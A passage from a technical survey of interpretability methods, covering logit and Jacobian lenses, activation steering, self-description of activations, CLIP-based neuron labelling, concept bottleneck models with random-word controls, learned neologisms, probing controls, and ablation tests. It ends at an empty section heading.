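Experiments that change the model's state provide better evidence than the lens's readings. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) steered models by adding vectors to their activations. Vectors computed from English text worked better than those computed from text in the language the model was reading and writing. This shows that English has a special role in the models, not only in the lens's readings. It doesn't show that the models use English words, because English text might give a better estimate of a direction shared across languages if the models have seen more of it.

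Gurnee and colleagues came closer to separating the two explanations. They asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and it answered 大 ("big"). In the intermediate layers, the Jacobian lens showed the English words "big", "bigger" and "Chinese". When they replaced the parts of the state along "big" and "bigger" with the equivalent parts along "long" and "longer", the model answered 长 ("long").

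The direction labelled "big" therefore determines the meaning of the answer, while something else in the state determines the language, so the direction does more than push the model to say an English word. It could be a shared concept whose nearest label is English, or an internal English word that later layers translate, as Gurnee and colleagues suggest when they say that the model "in some sense" thinks in English.

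Words that are ambiguous only in English could provide a sharper test. The French word "rive" means the bank of a river, which is "Ufer" in German. A model that translated it by way of the English word "bank" should sometimes give extra probability to the German word for a financial bank, while a model that used a shared concept of a riverbank should not.

### Words that appear without being used

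Gurnee and colleagues used the same kind of swap to test whether the words their lens shows affect the model's reasoning. When a prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider", and the model answered "8". When they swapped "spider" for "ant", it answered "6". On 50 such prompts, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

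Swapping the intermediate word, "spider", had its effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answer, "8". The model therefore seems to use the intermediate concept before it has worked out the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" vector just contained some of the answer.

Other tests show that a word in the lens can have no effect on the task at hand. The researchers gave the model eight passages without naming their languages, and swapped the language's name in the model's state for another. These are the results for a Spanish passage, with "Spanish" swapped for "French":

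| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Notice an inserted French sentence | Noticed | Noticed |

The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks, but the model relied on it only for the first two. The model must have used some other representation of Spanish to continue the passage.

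Conversely, when a word is missing from the lens, the model may still have the information and be using it. The model can break lines of text at roughly the right width, which requires keeping track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens while it did so. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and swapping those in the forties for those in the sixties changed the answer from "46" to "65".

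Even when a concept does appear, the lens describes only a small part of it. The researchers took the model's average state when it was asked about a concept and rebuilt as much of it as they could from 16 of the lens's word vectors, which typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. Yet when the model had to name something it was thinking of, swapping this small part for another concept's put the new concept among its top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in only 5%. These results support using the lens to read what the model can report, but it leaves out much of what the model represents.

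The lens also works only for concepts that fit in a single token. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", which a model may split into pieces. If only "photo" appears in the lens, a reader can't tell which word it came from. Gurnee and colleagues have tried to extend the lens to longer phrases, and *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) builds on it for the same purpose. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) divides its readings into important concepts and words that the model is about to output, so a single list may mix the two.

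### Letting a model describe its own activations

A language model can produce a sentence about a vector instead of a list of tokens. One method, Patchscopes, inserts the vector into a prompt designed to make the model describe it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a prompt that repeats "cat", "135" and "hello" in turn and ends with a question mark. The researcher replaces the model's state at the question mark with the vector, and the model should continue the pattern by naming what the vector contains.

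Researchers can also use the prompt to test for more than a name. For instance, they could insert the state for "United Kingdom" into a prompt about largest cities and check whether the model outputs "London". A correct answer shows that the state identifies the country, but not that it already contained "London", because the model could have worked out the city while answering. Barez and colleagues add that the inserted vector may put the model in a condition that never occurred in training, which can distort the model's description of the vector.

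LatentQA trains a model to answer questions about activations. Each training example combines an activation with a question and the correct answer. In one example, the activation comes from an instruction to evoke "a brief sense of triumphant hubris" in the next reply. The question is how the assistant crafts its responses, and the answer mentions self-assured victory. Two later methods, Predictive Concept Decoders and Activation Oracles, use more varied training data so that the model doesn't just memorise superficial associations.

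These models could give good answers without reading concepts from the activations. A model could reconstruct the original text from an activation and then infer the answer from that text. If the text described a tower in Paris, for example, it could answer "France" even if the first model had not represented the country. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found such failures to be severe and widespread. A convincing test would need questions whose answers can't be inferred from the text.

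Another approach trains a model to describe an activation well enough that the activation can be rebuilt from the description. Rebuilding the activation tests whether the description contains information about it, but a description that mostly repeats the input might also pass.

Gurnee and colleagues avoided the problem by adding a concept that wasn't in the text. They told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, added the lens's vector for a word such as "lightning" while Claude read the prompt, and asked what it noticed. Claude named the right concept in most trials. The vector for "lightning" made the model say the word when it was asked about the thought, but not earlier in its reply, so the vector wasn't simply forcing the word out. When they added the part of a concept's representation that the lens's words don't capture, the model rarely reported the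 concept, even at several times the strength. A model's own account may therefore miss much of what its activations contain.

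## Fixed word lists used as the inventory of possible concepts

Vocabulary projection can only return tokens from the model's own vocabulary. An image classifier has no vocabulary, so researchers must supply a list of words. Network dissection took its list from the Broden dataset, which has annotated images for every word. Newer methods need only the words, because CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, can score how well any word fits any picture.

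### How CLIP-Dissect chooses a word

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, label a unit in three steps:

1. Take a list of words and a collection of pictures without annotations. CLIP turns each word and each picture into a vector, and the product of the two vectors is a score for how well the word fits the picture.
2. Run the network under study on the same pictures and record the unit's average activation on each.
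3. Give the unit the word whose scores best match its activations.

The usual list is the 20,000 most common English words. A method using this list labelled the neurons in five layers of a ResNet-50 in about four minutes, while network dissection took more than four hours.

The formula used in step 3 greatly affects how often the labels are right. Oikarinen and Weng tested several on the network's output neurons, whose correct labels are the names of the 1,000 classes it was trained on. With those names as the list, cosine similarity picked the right one for 16% of the neurons, and their best formula for 95%. For each of the 100 pictures that activate a unit most, this formula converts CLIP's scores into probabilities that add up to 100% over the list. It ranks words higher if they are probable for all of these pictures, and lower if they fit many other units in the layer.

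CLIP's associations carry a surprising amount of information, although output neurons are easier to label than most and the right word was always on the list here. The method found the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons using a collection with no pictures of birds. It correctly labelled a heron neuron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, although anyone who checked the label against those pictures would have rejected it.

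### When the right word is missing

Suppose a unit responds to stripes, and the pictures that activate it most show a zebra, a striped shirt and a striped deckchair. CLIP might give these scores:

| Picture | "striped" | "zebra" | "shirt" | "beach" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A zebra | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| A striped shirt | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| A striped deckchair | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

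The procedure always returns the highest-scoring word on the list, even if no word on it fits. If we ignore the penalty and count the three pictures equally, this is the word with the highest total. The unit is labelled "striped" if that word is on the list. If it isn't, the label is "zebra", although two of the three pictures contain no zebra. If "zebra" is missing too, the label is "shirt".

Removing the right word can also make the wrong one look better. With all four words on the list, softmax gives "zebra" a probability of 72% for the first picture. Without "striped", this rises to 98%, because the remaining probabilities have to add up to 100%. (The penalty in the real formula may offset some of this.)

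Oikarinen and Weng report a unit labeled "zebra" that probably just detects stripes. The word list doesn't seem to be at fault, since a unit in another network got the label "stripes". The method relies on a second model, CLIP, which can confuse a property with the objects that usually have it. Another unit seems to respond to blue but was labeled "underwater", a mistake that human annotators also made. CLIP also treats written words as evidence of objects, so a unit that responds to lettering could be named after whatever the signs in its pictures advertise.

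One remedy is to reject labels with low scores. Oikarinen and Weng suggest a cut-off that keeps 70% of the units they examined in one network and 78% in another. Labels above the cut-off averaged 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well they fit the unit's top ten pictures, and the rest averaged 0.53. The cut-off helps, but a label like "zebra" could still pass.

They also asked online raters to rate their agreement with the labels from 1 to 5. The method's labels averaged 3.57, and words drawn at random from the list averaged 2.61. Because even random words scored near the middle of the scale, a rating in that range is weak evidence that a label fits.

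### Splitting an embedding into words

Instead of choosing one word, we can write CLIP's vector for a picture as a weighted sum of a few word vectors. If **x** is the picture's vector and **t**_i is the vector for word *i*, the weights w_i are the non-negative numbers that minimise

‖**x** − Σ w_i **t**_i‖² + λ Σ w_i

This is the loss of a sparse autoencoder, except that the word list fixes the dictionary in advance. If "striped" is missing, the sum might represent the deckchair as a lot of "beach" and a little "zebra". Unlike a single best match, the sum leaves a measurable error, which can show that the words don't cover everything in the vector. But as with sparse autoencoders, a small error doesn't show that the words are right.

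Another method, DN-CBM, trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's vectors, then names each latent after the word from a fixed list whose vector is nearest to the latent's decoder direction. The list therefore limits only the names, since the latents are learned without it. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such latents can classify 200 species of birds. When about five latents had to account for nearly all of each decision, accuracy was 38% or 48%, depending on the version of CLIP. An ordinary network trained on the birds reached 77%.

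### How the probing dataset changes the explanation

The choice of pictures also affects the labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran network dissection on 123 neurons of a scene classifier, once with each of two parts of Broden, ADE20k and Pascal. Sixty neurons got very different labels. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The label from one dataset usually scored below the 0.04 cut-off on the other, which counts against the possibility that these neurons are polysemantic.

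Concept activation vectors also changed with the dataset. For 32 concepts, the vectors from the two datasets were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.078. Yet each set of vectors detected its concepts fairly well on its own dataset.

The researchers also explained the classifier's predictions as weighted sums of concepts. With ADE20k, the main concepts for a hockey arena included "grandstand" and "ice rink". With Pascal, they were "plaything" and "road". "Dog" was also important for corn fields with Pascal, perhaps because dogs appear in 12% of its pictures, compared with 0.5% in ADE20k. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing pictures similar to those the network was trained on.

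#### Concepts that are harder than the class

If a network recognises bathrooms by their toilets and showers, it must be able to recognise toilets and showers. To see how plausible such explanations are, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect Broden's concepts from a network's activations. On an accuracy measure that corrects for how common each concept is, the median concept scored 7.6%, while the median scene class scored 37.5%. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, all of which were harder to detect than bathrooms.

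This comparison somewhat favours the scenes, because their scores came from a network trained to recognise them, while the scores for concepts came from only a linear classifier on top of existing activations. The result still casts doubt on any explanation in which the network finds the parts first and infers the room from them.

#### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked 125 people to mark which concepts were present in pictures and then guess which of four classes the model had predicted. People found 72% of the concepts present when they had 8 to check, but only 57% when they had 32. They guessed the class correctly 63% to 65% of the time, barely better than the 60% for people who saw only example pictures for each class. When offered explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, 82% of people preferred 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% wanted 64, whereas network dissection's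 list has more than a thousand.

### Concept lists written by language models

A concept bottleneck model builds the word list into the classifier. It scores a picture for each concept on the list, then predicts the class from those scores alone. Early versions needed people to annotate pictures with concepts, but now a language model often writes the list.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) queries a language model six times for each class, then discards concepts that are longer than 30 characters, too similar to a class name, or nearly the same as another concept. For a dataset with 100 classes, this reduced the average from 26 concepts per class to 17, but the total is still far more than people can keep track of.

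These filters don't check whether a concept can be seen. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) found "a Mohs hardness of 10", "loud, rasping voice" and "a trackpad or mouse" in published, already filtered lists for classifying birds. A unit named "loud, rasping voice" must be responding to something in the picture other than a voice. General word lists may work better than these tailored ones. They raised accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points in four networks in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025).

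### Random words in place of concepts

A bottleneck model with many concepts may not depend on what those concepts mean for its accuracy. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) replaced the concepts for the 200 bird species with random phrases of one to five English words, and used CLIP to score each picture against them. With 512 phrases, the classifier did as well as with features written by GPT-3, and with 256 it did almost as well. With 64, accuracy fell sharply.

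Random words work because many different scores together can preserve everything in the picture's vector. Suppose the vector has only two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the class depends on *a* − *b*. If "jurisprudence" happens to score 2*a* + *b* and "fifth" scores *a* + *b*, a linear classifier can calculate

2 × (2*a* + *b*) − 3 × (*a* + *b*) = *a* − *b*

and get the right answer, although neither word has anything to do with it. With 512 numbers, 512 words are enough if their vectors point in sufficiently different directions. Researchers call this information leakage, because the scores carry information about the class that has nothing to do with the concepts' names. *VLG-CBM* (2024) finds that even an untrained concept layer can leak.

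Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a related problem. In many recent designs, one matrix W_c turns the picture's vector into concept scores, and another, W_f, turns the scores into classes. Since

W_f(W_c **x**) = (W_f W_c)**x**

the two steps amount to a single linear classifier, which may not need the concepts at all. Models of this kind reached over 85% accuracy on 100 classes of everyday pictures with random strings such as "yeoxs" as concepts, and also with terms from Roman law. Tapli and colleagues add a nonlinear step to the calculation of the scores, so that the matrices can't merge, and report that accuracy then reflects how relevant the concepts are. They want comparisons with irrelevant words to become standard practice, and *Concept Flow Models* (2026) already includes random phrases as a baseline.

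The concept labels on training pictures can also reveal which class each picture belongs to. VLG-CBM assigns each concept to particular bird species and looks for it only in pictures of those species. If "red wings" is assigned to one species, the unit for "red wings" can score well just by recognising that species. De Santis and colleagues found that this model nearly matched an ordinary network while using only one or two concepts per decision, and that it did equally well with random words as concept names.

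When they checked every concept on all the pictures instead, accuracy fell, and real concepts did slightly better than random words when only a few concepts could contribute to each decision. Their own method had a clearer advantage over random words with three to five concepts, but not with ten or more. The names therefore matter most when the model can use only a few concepts, which is also when people can follow its explanations. Even then, random words worked much better than guessing.

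A similar control produced a similar result for longer prompts. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with the name of each class, and adding descriptions such as "waffle, which has a round shape" improves its accuracy. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, replaced descriptions written by GPT-3 with random words and characters. Across eight datasets, average accuracy was 57.34% with no descriptions, 58.56% with GPT-3's and 58.57% with the random ones. The class name stayed in the prompt, so the random text didn't have to identify the class. The gain seems to come from averaging over many prompts. Meaningful text did help when it resolved an ambiguity, for example by telling CLIP that all the classes were food.

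### Whether the units match their names

A classifier can leak information and still have units that detect what their names describe. De Santis and colleagues tested the units by checking how well each one's score separated new pictures with its concept from those without it. Guessing would score 50% and perfect separation 100%.

| Method and dataset | Average over all concepts | Average over the worst tenth |
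|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM, birds | 62% | 46% |
| De Santis and colleagues' method, birds | 90% | 79% |
| VLG-CBM, skin lesions | 73% | 53% |
| De Santis and colleagues' method, skin lesions | 81% | 67% |

The version of VLG-CBM discussed here checks every concept on all the pictures. A language model wrote its concepts without access to the network. De Santis and colleagues instead trained a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations, had GPT-4.1 name each latent from pictures, and trained new units to detect the named concepts. It makes sense that a network is better at detecting things it has already learned to distinguish.

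The comparison has a serious weakness because other models labelled which pictures contained each concept, and the two methods used different labelling models. A high score therefore shows that a unit's responses match those labels, but the responses and labels could both be wrong in the same way. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that high scores don't prove units learned their concepts as intended, and that researchers have no systematic way to rule out spurious correlations.

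### Captions instead of a list

Another response to the forced choice is to let a model write the label freely. MILAN, published in 2022, learns from captions people wrote for the pictures that most activate a neuron, then generates captions for new neurons. It can produce phrases such as "horizontal stripes" without choosing them from a list. In principle, it could accurately label the vertical-rails unit, for which Broden had no word.

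In Oikarinen and Weng's comparison, MILAN sometimes wrote very accurate captions, but many were too general, such as "vehicles" for a unit that responded to buses. MILAN's labels for output neurons were also less similar in meaning to the true class names than those from CLIP-Dissect, the researchers' own method, though this test favours short names over captions. They also found that a version of MILAN trained only on neurons from scene classifiers had trouble with concepts such as spiders in an object classifier. A captioning model can write any sentence, but it is still limited by what it has learned to describe.

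GPT-4.1 was trained on far more varied data, but it can overinterpret images. De Santis and colleagues found that some latents for skin lesions had names about skin tone, probably because the highlighting drew attention to the skin around the lesion. They treat each name as a hypothesis, so they train new units instead of using the latents directly.

### New words for a model's concepts

Perhaps no existing word fits a given concept in a model. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and models divide up the world differently, so researchers should coin words for models' concepts. Calling a neuron's concept "sentiment" encourages people to assume it matches the human idea. A new word, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", reminds them that it probably doesn't. They argue that new words would be useful even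 if a long enough description in ordinary words could express any concept. Without the word "house", people would struggle to talk about houses, because they would have to describe one each time, and they couldn't form words such as "houseboat".

Researchers can create a new word for a concept by adding a token to a language model's vocabulary and training only that token's vector, on examples of answers that do and don't fit the concept. In one experiment, they had the model Gemma score its own answers and trained a word for the ones it rated highly. Asking for answers that were extremely "good" in this new sense produced an average score of 3.8 out of 5, while asking for the opposite produced 3.2.

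Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven kinds of answer and asked Gemma what each word meant. A second model summarised its replies as an instruction. To test these descriptions, the researchers put them in the prompt in place of the new word. This table shows how far each moved the answers from Gemma's usual behaviour towards the training examples:

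| Kind of answer | New word | Description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence long | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Uses "like" often | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions often produce the right behaviour, but they can do so without being accurate. The one for wrong answers is an instruction to be unhelpful, for example by using random strings of characters and misspellings. This would produce wrong answers, but so would many other instructions.

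Some synonyms would never have come from a list written by people. Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for the word that produces one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened answers from another model, Gemini. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. A researcher choosing labels by their ordinary meaning would reject "lack", although it predicts the model's behaviour quite well.

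New words are also useful for controlling models. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found that new words changed a model's behaviour more effectively than a common form of fine-tuning with the same data and settings. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tied a harmful behaviour to a new token during training, then removed the token so that users couldn't type it. This worked for several behaviours but failed for sycophancy and harassment.

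There is less evidence that new words reveal concepts a model already has. People chose most of the concepts in these experiments and supplied or generated examples of them. Training can find a vector that produces short answers even if the model did not already represent "short answer" as a single concept.

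## What it takes to show that a model detects, represents or uses a concept

The claims that a unit detects a concept, represents it or is used for it each need separate evidence. The dog direction in the two-neuron layer described at the start can illustrate all three. Suppose the layer belongs to a network that writes captions for photographs, and this unit counts as firing when the projection onto its direction is above 3.5.

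### When a unit detects dogs

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 10,000 photographs, 500 of which show dogs. The unit fires on 450 of the dog photographs and 95 others. It therefore fires on 90% of the dog photographs, 83% of the photographs that activate it show a dog, and its IoU with "dog" is 0.76. Few named units fit their labels this well. The Monarch butterfly unit, for instance, either misses most Monarchs or fires mostly on other things, depending on the threshold.

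These figures would mean little if the researcher had picked the photographs by looking at what activates the unit, or if the collection contained nothing that resembles a dog. Zhang and colleagues define three levels of fit between a unit and a concept, all of which concern only when the unit fires:

- *Detection* means that the unit fires on every example of the concept. It may also fire on other things.
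- *Separation* means that it fires on every example and on nothing else in the data.
- *Approximation* means that the fit also holds outside the data, to within a chosen error.

A unit that is always active detects every concept under the first definition. Claiming that a unit detects dogs in the ordinary sense requires something close to separation, and relying on it for new photographs requires something close to approximation.

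A label often fails at the last step. Zhang and colleagues looked for first-letter latents in 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. In only 5% of cases, the best candidate fired on roughly the words that start with the letter. The latent for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". A rule describing when it fires scored 0.93 on tokens held out from the sample, but only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary. The SAE seems to have learned something like "B near the start".

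Their theory also shows why a concept may have no unit of its own. Since an ordinary SAE latent has a flat boundary, it can separate dogs from everything else only if some flat boundary does. Otherwise, several latents may separate them together, if each fires only for dogs. In one artificial example, the best single latent had an F1 of 0.405, while a group of seven reached 0.887.

The right label may be missing from the list of candidates. Räz compares this risk to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument, that the best explanation in a limited set may still be false. He recommends checking a concept with several methods that work in different ways, such as a concept activation vector and an artificial image that maximises the unit's activation. If the results agree, we have more reason to trust the label, though the methods could still share a fault. He also suggests building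 artificial datasets in which the intermediate concepts, such as body parts and textures, have labels too.

### What a successful probe shows

If no single unit fits, a researcher can train a probe to predict from the whole layer whether a photograph shows a dog. Because the probe learns from labelled examples, some of its success may come from the probe rather than the layer. In a layer of 768 numbers, a linear probe can fit any labelling of 769 photographs perfectly, unless their activations happen to line up in a special way. Its accuracy on the photographs it learned from is therefore not evidence about the layer, and even its accuracy on new photographs needs a baseline for comparison.

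Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a comparison that became standard. They studied probes that read a word's part of speech from ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising which word has which. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

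| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can learn almost any assignment of tags to words. A similar control for the dog probe would randomly label each kind of thing in the photographs "yes" or "no", so that poodles and teapots might be "yes" and beagles and snow "no". If the same kind of probe learned these random labels nearly as well as it learned "dog", its success with dogs would not show that the layer groups dogs together.

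Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey still presents selectivity as the check on probes, but selectivity can be low even when the probe isn't too powerful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a layer can't contain the control task's random tags. A layer usually contains the word's identity, which determines the tag, so a probe may do well on the control task because that identity is easy to read from the layer. Hewitt and Liang noticed something similar. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first but more selective, perhaps because the first layer makes word identity more accessible.

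Other measures don't use random tags. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how compactly the correct labels can be transmitted with the help of the activations, so a probe gets a worse score if it needs more data or a more complex model to reach the same accuracy. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measure only what a layer adds to a baseline, such as the word itself. With that correction, they could read parts of speech from deeper layers than earlier work had suggested.

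Even with a good control, a probe can find information that the network doesn't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training models on sentence pairs in which a property such as tense could not help with the task. Probes could still decode the property from the models' activations. Similarly, a network that only sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes might carry accurate information about dogs as a by-product of processing fur and legs.

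### How a dog unit could be wrong

Suppose 70 of the 10,000 photographs show wolves, and the dog unit fires on 60 of them. Changing its label to "dog or wolf" raises its IoU from 0.76 to 0.84, because 60 false alarms become correct detections. The firing pattern therefore can't show whether the unit represents dogs and misfires on wolves, or represents both.

The philosopher Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria that can help with this problem:

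- *Information*: the layer's activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform a task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activations for a particular input could be wrong about the property.

A successful probe is enough for the first criterion, but the other two require interventions. To test for use, a researcher makes the information about the property less certain, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. For a model continuing "the man with the children", removing the information about number should bring the probabilities of "is" and "are" closer together. A switch from "is" to "was" would not show that the model uses information about number, because both verbs are singular.

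To test for misrepresentation, the researcher takes a case in which the system fails and corrects the suspected error in its activations. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, editing the activations to represent "waltzes" as a noun, while leaving their other information unchanged, should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

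The same test could settle whether the dog unit represents dogs alone or dogs and wolves together, two labels that fit nearly the same photographs. Suppose the network captions a photograph of a wolf "a dog in the snow", and the researcher lowers the unit to the value it has when there is no dog. If the unit represents dogs alone, the caption should improve, perhaps to "a wolf in the snow". If it represents dogs and wolves together, lowering it removes correct information, so the caption should get worse, perhaps to "a bear in the snow".

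Harding's criteria for representation include use, so claims about representation and use overlap. We can still distinguish them by naming the task. The dog unit may represent dogs because the network uses it to write captions, even if the network doesn't use it to judge whether a photograph is blurred. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes the resulting claims less general. It also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, because representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the misrepresentation criterion redundant for deciding when a model has beliefs.

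But without such a criterion, it's hard to say what would make a label false rather than a worse fit than another. The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues that measures of shared information can't supply a standard of error. If a language model's task is to predict text, a state that leads it to repeat a popular falsehood may serve that task well. Harding avoids this problem by stipulating the task, so a researcher has to say what counts as success before calling any activation a mistake.

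### Removing a concept from a layer

The usual test of use is ablation. A researcher removes the dog direction from the activations and checks whether the captions get worse. Either result can mislead if the layer stores the information more than once. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the simplest example, a layer that stores the same value twice, as (*y*, *y*). Suppose *y* is 1 when there is a dog, and a probe reads only the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, *y*). The network then stops mentioning dogs if later layers read the first copy, but nothing changes if they read the second. In both cases, a new probe can still detect the dog, so neither result shows what the network would do without the information. The sentiment neuron is a real example of this redundancy, since a classifier did almost as well without it.

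Jiang found the same problem in small sequence models trained to track simple quantities, such as how deeply brackets are nested. In a transformer, deleting the probe's direction lowered accuracy by close to a third, yet a new probe could still read the depth perfectly. A larger model, a pretrained Mamba, had to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd. Deleting one direction lowered its accuracy by only 0.02%, but when Jiang removed the information more thoroughly, the model lost almost all its accuracy. The small drop therefore didn't show that the model could do without the information.

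The more thorough method is iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear probe to find the concept.
2. Delete the probe's direction from the activations.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing.
4. Run the rest of the model on the reduced activations and see how its output changes.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) introduced this kind of test as *amnesic probing*, because the model has to run without its information about the property. In BERT, they found that a probe's accuracy for a linguistic property did not predict how much the model's word predictions depended on that property. Jiang also found that a probe often reads a variable best at a different layer from the one where deleting the variable impairs the model most.

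Deleting many directions can harm a model regardless of what they contain, so both studies compare the damage with the damage from deleting random directions. In Jiang's two pretrained models, removing the target reduced relative accuracy by 71% and 89%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. This is strong evidence that the models relied on something in the deleted space.

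If removing the directions that carry "dog" from a layer makes the captions worse, that is only limited evidence that the captions needed "dog" in particular. Harding points out that this method can also change what the layer encodes about other properties. The same directions may also carry "animal" or "fur", and the captions could get worse because the network has lost those. Harding suggests training probes for the other properties too, and checking that their predictions stay roughly the same. The method also removes only what a linear probe can read, so information about the dog that is encoded nonlinearly may remain.

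### Whether selective units matter

Researchers disagreed early on about whether the individual neurons, or units, with the clearest labels matter at all. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, removed units from image networks and found that a unit's selectivity for one class poorly predicted how much the network's overall accuracy fell. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that removing a selective unit could substantially reduce accuracy on particular classes, even when overall accuracy hardly changed.

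Removing a unit can make a network much worse at recognising one class while barely changing its overall accuracy. Suppose a network sorts pictures into 1,000 equally common classes, and removing the dog unit lowers its accuracy on one breed from 80% to 40% without affecting the other classes. Overall accuracy then falls by only 0.04 percentage points. Removing a unit that responds to edges everywhere could lower overall accuracy far more, even though that unit isn't selective for any class. The change in overall accuracy shows whether a unit matters to the network as a whole. Someone who claims that the network uses a unit to recognise dogs should measure how removing it affects accuracy on dogs, and check that accuracy on other classes falls less.

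Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ran tests of this kind in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They ranked the 512 units in one layer of a scene classifier by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on a given scene. Removing the 20 most important units left the network close to guessing whether a picture showed that scene, while removing the other 492 did little harm. The researchers chose the 20 units for their effect, so some damage was certain, as with the knowledge neurons. The units' names are more informative, because network dissection had assigned them without using these effects and they often made sense for the scene. For example, the units that mattered most for ski resorts included detectors for snow and mountains.

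The same study also tested units in a network that generates pictures of churches, where their effects are easier to see. When the researchers switched off the units labelled "tree", the trees disappeared and the network filled the space with plausible buildings. When they switched on the "door" units, a door appeared on a wall but not in the sky. This is good evidence that each group of units affects whether the network draws the object named in its label. The effect also depends on the surroundings, so "door" describes only one part of a larger computation. Because the researchers changed many units at once, the result doesn't show that any single unit controls doors.

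### Interventions that work through an unused pathway

Intervening on a direction can produce exactly the expected result even if the model never uses that direction in normal operation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). Jiang summarises it as an effect that runs through a dormant parallel pathway.

Suppose a layer contains three numbers. A is 1 for dogs, but later layers ignore it. B would affect the output, but it is 0 for every ordinary photograph. C is 1 for dogs, and later layers do read it. The network's score for "dog" is C + 2B. Now suppose a researcher studies the direction that weights A and B equally, (0.71, 0.71, 0):

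| | A | B | C | Score for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Photograph without a dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No dog, but the direction set to its value for a dog | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog, but the direction removed | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

In normal operation the direction has no effect, since later layers ignore A, and B is always 0. Yet by the usual standards, the network uses this direction. It detects dogs perfectly, because A does. Setting it to its value for a dog raises the score to 1, and removing it from a photograph of a dog lowers the score to 0. These interventions work because they push B to values that never otherwise occur.

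The researcher could discover this by replacing A, B and C, one at a time, with the values they have for a real dog. Only replacing C would change the score. Another warning sign is an intervention that pushes activations far outside their normal range, as when researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum. A convincing test changes a unit by amounts that occur naturally and follows the effect through the parts of the network that normally carry it. The two ablations of latent 1085, with and without its "starts with S" component, came closer to this standard.

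### AxBench and the replies to it

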